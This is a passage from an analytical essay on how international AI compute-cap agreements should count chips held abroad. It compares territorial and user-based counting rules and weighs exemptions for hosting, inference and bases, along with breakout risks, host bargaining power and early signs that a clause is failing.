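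The fourth row could easily result from an undefined phrase such as "within its jurisdiction". If Tenant takes it to mean territory and Landlord takes it to mean use, 43% of the chips go uncounted, even though neither has lied. The fifth row overcounts. Its three totals add up to 4.9 million because 0.1 million chips are counted twice and 0.4 million are counted three times. This rule would suit a register of chips but not a cap on them.

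The last row uses the strict counting rule from the sample article, which assigns every chip to exactly one party. A chip would go uncounted only if its user, owner and host all came from outside the agreement. Tenant's 0.5 million chips in Outsider are still a weak point, because inspectors can't go there and the count depends on Tenant's own records.

Host's cap restrains Tenant less than one might expect. Suppose the caps are 1.5 million for Tenant, 0.5 million for Host and 1.5 million for Landlord. Under the territorial rule, Tenant is 0.3 million over and Host is 0.2 million over, while Landlord has room for 0.5 million more. If the surplus chips move to Landlord's territory, all three parties are exactly at their caps and no chips are switched off. Tenant still uses 2.8 million. As long as some party has room to spare, territorial caps limit only the parties' combined total.

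Under the user rule, Tenant loses 1.3 million. But the 0.8 million it was renting still exist, and their owners will look for other customers. An agreement meant to limit the world's total compute, rather than Tenant's share, would also need a production cap. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the executive council set one, so that parties can replace old chips and expand modestly without building a stockpile.

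### Training far away and inference nearby

A company can train a model thousands of kilometres from its users, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done in South-East Asia. Being close to users matters more for inference because people wait for each answer, though *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists exceptions, such as meeting summaries and document review.

Luo and Yang's *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) sorts inference by how much delay users will accept. It allows 100 to 300 milliseconds for interactive chat, 500 to 1,500 milliseconds for ordinary online questions, 5 to 60 seconds for agents working in the background, and minutes to hours for batches of documents. These are simulation assumptions rather than measurements, but they are good enough for a rough test.

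A signal takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back through 4,500 kilometres of fibre each way. Luo and Yang allow another 20 milliseconds for routing where they lack measurements, so each exchange takes about 65 milliseconds. A background agent that makes ten exchanges is delayed by 0.65 seconds, which hardly matters if its user will wait five seconds. A chat service that makes two is delayed by 130 milliseconds, which is too long for the strictest latency budget but acceptable for the looser one. Distance therefore prevents only the most latency-sensitive inference from moving abroad.

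Other obstacles may matter more. Luo and Yang point out that a data centre keeps intermediate results from a conversation, so moving the conversation elsewhere means recomputing them. Laws on personal data can also forbid a company from sending requests abroad. A company can still handle a conversation abroad from the start if the law allows it.

Inference is also easier to distribute, even across clusters too small to declare. Scher and colleagues' definition sets a threshold of 16 H100e and also allows an undeclared cluster up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes 1,000 gigabytes, so it would fit.

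The same exemption can thus be safe for a limit on one activity and damaging for a limit on the other:

| Exemption | Limit on training | Limit on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Harmless if the chips have no power | Harmless if the chips have no power |
| Temporary stays | Dangerous if they last more than a few weeks, since the weights can go home afterwards | Adds capacity only during the stay |
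| Bases and protected premises | Tolerable if the site is too small for a useful run | More serious, because small sites add up |
| Hosting | Defeats the limit unless the host admits inspectors | Adds capacity for all but the most impatient users |
| Remote access | A ceiling per site stops most large runs | Only a total per customer works |
| Existing contracts | A ban on new large runs removes most of the danger | The extra capacity lasts as long as the contracts |

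Some states will propose a further exemption for inference, so that they can limit training without interrupting services that people use. This exemption would need a physical safeguard, because most AI chips can do both training and inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking a group of chips, for example 128, with fast connections but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. If that outside connection carried 100 megabits a second, answers totalling 100,000 words a second would use about a twentieth of it. Sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 22 hours over the same connection, and a training run needs thousands of updates.

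The United States considered a similar condition in March 2026. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them from joining a larger cluster.

Slow links will become a weaker safeguard as researchers learn to train with less communication. The exemption also has to be limited to certain uses of inference. Brookings counts inference for research as part of developing frontier models, and a laboratory could run thousands of experiments under a clause written for chatbots. "Inference for outside customers" would be better wording.

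### Faster breakout

In an AI agreement, breakout means that a party abandons the limit, openly or in secret, and tries to get ahead before the others can respond. Hosted chips make this faster. The party can bring them home, which requires aircraft and a building with enough electricity, or put them to a forbidden use where they are, which may require only new instructions sent over the network.

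*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses construction times to set how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is enough for the parties to stay ahead of an outsider that has obtained chips and is starting to build.

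This delay doesn't apply to hosted chips, because the building already exists. At 40% of its rated speed, a site with 200,000 H100e could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. A four-month notice period would still be useful if a party withdrew openly, but only if its companies lost access to foreign data centres on the day it gave notice.

A state can also gain compute by removing the customers who rent it. Landlord uses 0.3 million H100e but owns 1.4 million. If its government ordered the companies to drop those customers, it could use almost five times as much compute without exceeding its cap of 1.5 million. A user rule needs a second provision for such states, perhaps a limit on how quickly a party's use may rise.

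*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how extra compute affects an agreement. It models two countries that pause frontier development, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. But Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it cheated a year into the pause, and 5.7 months after two years.

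The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. The less time it has, the more monitoring the countries need to make cheating unattractive, but neither will accept monitoring that burdens it more than the agreement benefits it. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

If the follower can raise its compute from 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e by taking back chips held abroad, it gains the equivalent of 5.4 months of growth at Gan's rate. The agreement would then lose its support in about month 13.5 instead of month 18.9.

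A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Since 4.4 months is below the 6.9-month minimum, the agreement in the main example would fail from the first day. It could start if monitoring cost half as much, because the minimum would fall to about 3.4 months.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and nobody knows what the governments would pay, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. The model also gives a reason to count chips abroad under a cap. Doing so would stop the growth that shortens the catch-up time, whereas a territorial cap would let it continue in other countries.

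One answer to recall and redirection is to let others switch the chips off. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause agreed between the United States and China, includes software that would eventually let either country halt the chips in a data centre, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This would counter redirection wherever the chips were. But a host such as Malaysia would have to let either of two foreign governments shut down its data centres, including the parts that serve its hospitals and banks. It would probably ask for a key of its own, or at least a guarantee that local services would keep running.

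### Unequal gains and the hosts' bargaining power

Exemptions favor states that are already in a position to use them. Under a territorial rule, a state with ten allies like Host could use the unused part of each ally's cap. If each ally had a cap of 0.5 million H100e and used 0.2 million itself, the state could place 3.0 million with them. A rival with one such ally could place only 0.3 million. The rival would see little point in a cap that was equal only on paper, and might ask for a limit on each alliance's total, like the CFE treaty's limit on tanks.

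States that supply chips may also favour their allies, as the United States did in the AI Diffusion Rule. Other governments will remember that rule when the United States proposes an exemption for trusted partners.

An exemption for bases helps only the few states that have them. An exemption for existing contracts rewards whoever rented the most before the talks ended, so, like an exemption for shipments under way, it needs an early cut-off date.

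Hosts gain bargaining power from any rule that makes their territory scarce. With a territorial cap, Host can charge foreign companies for room under the cap, so it has a reason to demand a higher one as a condition of joining. Every increase then gives Tenant room for more chips. Under a user rule, Tenant gains nothing from a higher cap for Host, so the other parties can be more generous.

A host gains more leverage once a large cluster is in place and expensive to move. Brookings warns that the United States might have to promise to defend countries where its training clusters are concentrated.

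The suppliers have power over hosts as well. The March 2026 draft that Reuters described would have required foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 American chips to get assurances from their governments, and it might have required visits by US officials for installations of up to 200,000. For larger exports, the United States was considering whether to demand investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former US official quoted in the report, thought the rules could help against diversion but worried that the government wanted them for leverage over allies.

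Outsider's position is strongest at the beginning, when it can offer Tenant a place the inspectors cannot go. That position weakens if the parties stop selling chips to Outsider. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If Outsider's 0.5 million H100e wore out evenly over five years, it would have 0.3 million left after two, and newer chips elsewhere would make the remaining ones less attractive. This assumes that Outsider cannot make its own chips or buy them from another non-party.

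### Strict clauses or exemptions

One argument for strict clauses is that a single open country may be enough to undermine the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors can't tell what the chips in a monitored facility are doing, they can still have the whole facility switched off as a last resort, which they can't do at an exempt site.

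Supporters of exemptions reply that a strict agreement might have very few members. Finke argues that states will want a way out in case their view of AI's risks and benefits changes, and that a state which feels too constrained is more likely to cheat. This is a good argument for a withdrawal clause but a weaker one for leaving chips out of the count. A host that dislikes the agreement can give notice and leave, and the other members will then know it is no longer bound. If it stays in under a broad exemption, they may not know how far the limits still apply to it.

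The commercial argument is stronger against rules on location than against rules on use. Companies build abroad because electricity is cheaper or cleaner there, or because they can get a permit sooner. A strict user rule lets them continue, since it counts the same number of H100e against them wherever the chips are. Baker and colleagues make a related point about US export controls. If governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. The verification methods need more development, so for now the companies would have to accept inspectors.

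Small data centres would lose more than large ones. Scher and colleagues would let large sites stay where they are, but might move small clusters into bigger facilities, where the owners could use them remotely. They consider this a modest burden because many companies already rent from the cloud. The burden would be greater for a hospital or bank that bought its own chips to keep its data in the building, so a strict agreement should probably exempt some of these owners from relocation while still counting their chips.

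Concerns about sovereignty and allied defence are harder to satisfy. A government may accept a cap on its military computing but refuse to let a rival's inspectors enter the building. Scher and colleagues' draft allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites. This protects secrets better than ordinary inspection and upholds the limit better than a complete exemption. But rivals will suspect the monitoring equipment, and the host may object to foreign devices on its soil.

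Allies could also argue that shared data centres strengthen their common defence, as American support for British Trident does. They can still share data centres under the user rule, as long as they divide the H100e between their caps. This is awkward if both use the same system and neither wants to reveal how much it uses.

### Signs that a clause is failing

A clause can fail long before anyone proves a violation. These signs should make the parties look more closely, though some of them have innocent explanations:

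- The parties' declarations add up to much less than the number of chips produced, after subtracting those destroyed or sold to non-parties. In the four-state example, the parties would declare 2.3 million H100e out of 4.0 million if each picked its own rule.
- Exempt chips increase faster than counted ones.
- The same chips keep returning to a foreign site for another "temporary" stay.
- A host imports far more chips than its own companies could use, or a storage site draws as much electricity as a working data centre.
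- Companies sell chips shortly before a reporting date and then rent them from the buyer.
- Many customers rent just less than the amount that would require a report.
- A state's companies release models that its declared compute could hardly have trained. Better algorithms can produce the same result, so this sign is weak by itself.
- Parties approve exceptions in confidence, as the Iran deal's commission did before Iran stored heavy water in Oman.

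The gap between production and declarations is probably the best early warning, because it doesn't depend on access to any one host. The parties could agree in advance on how large a gap automatically triggers inspections, since a state that benefits from the gap will otherwise have an incentive to ask for more time.
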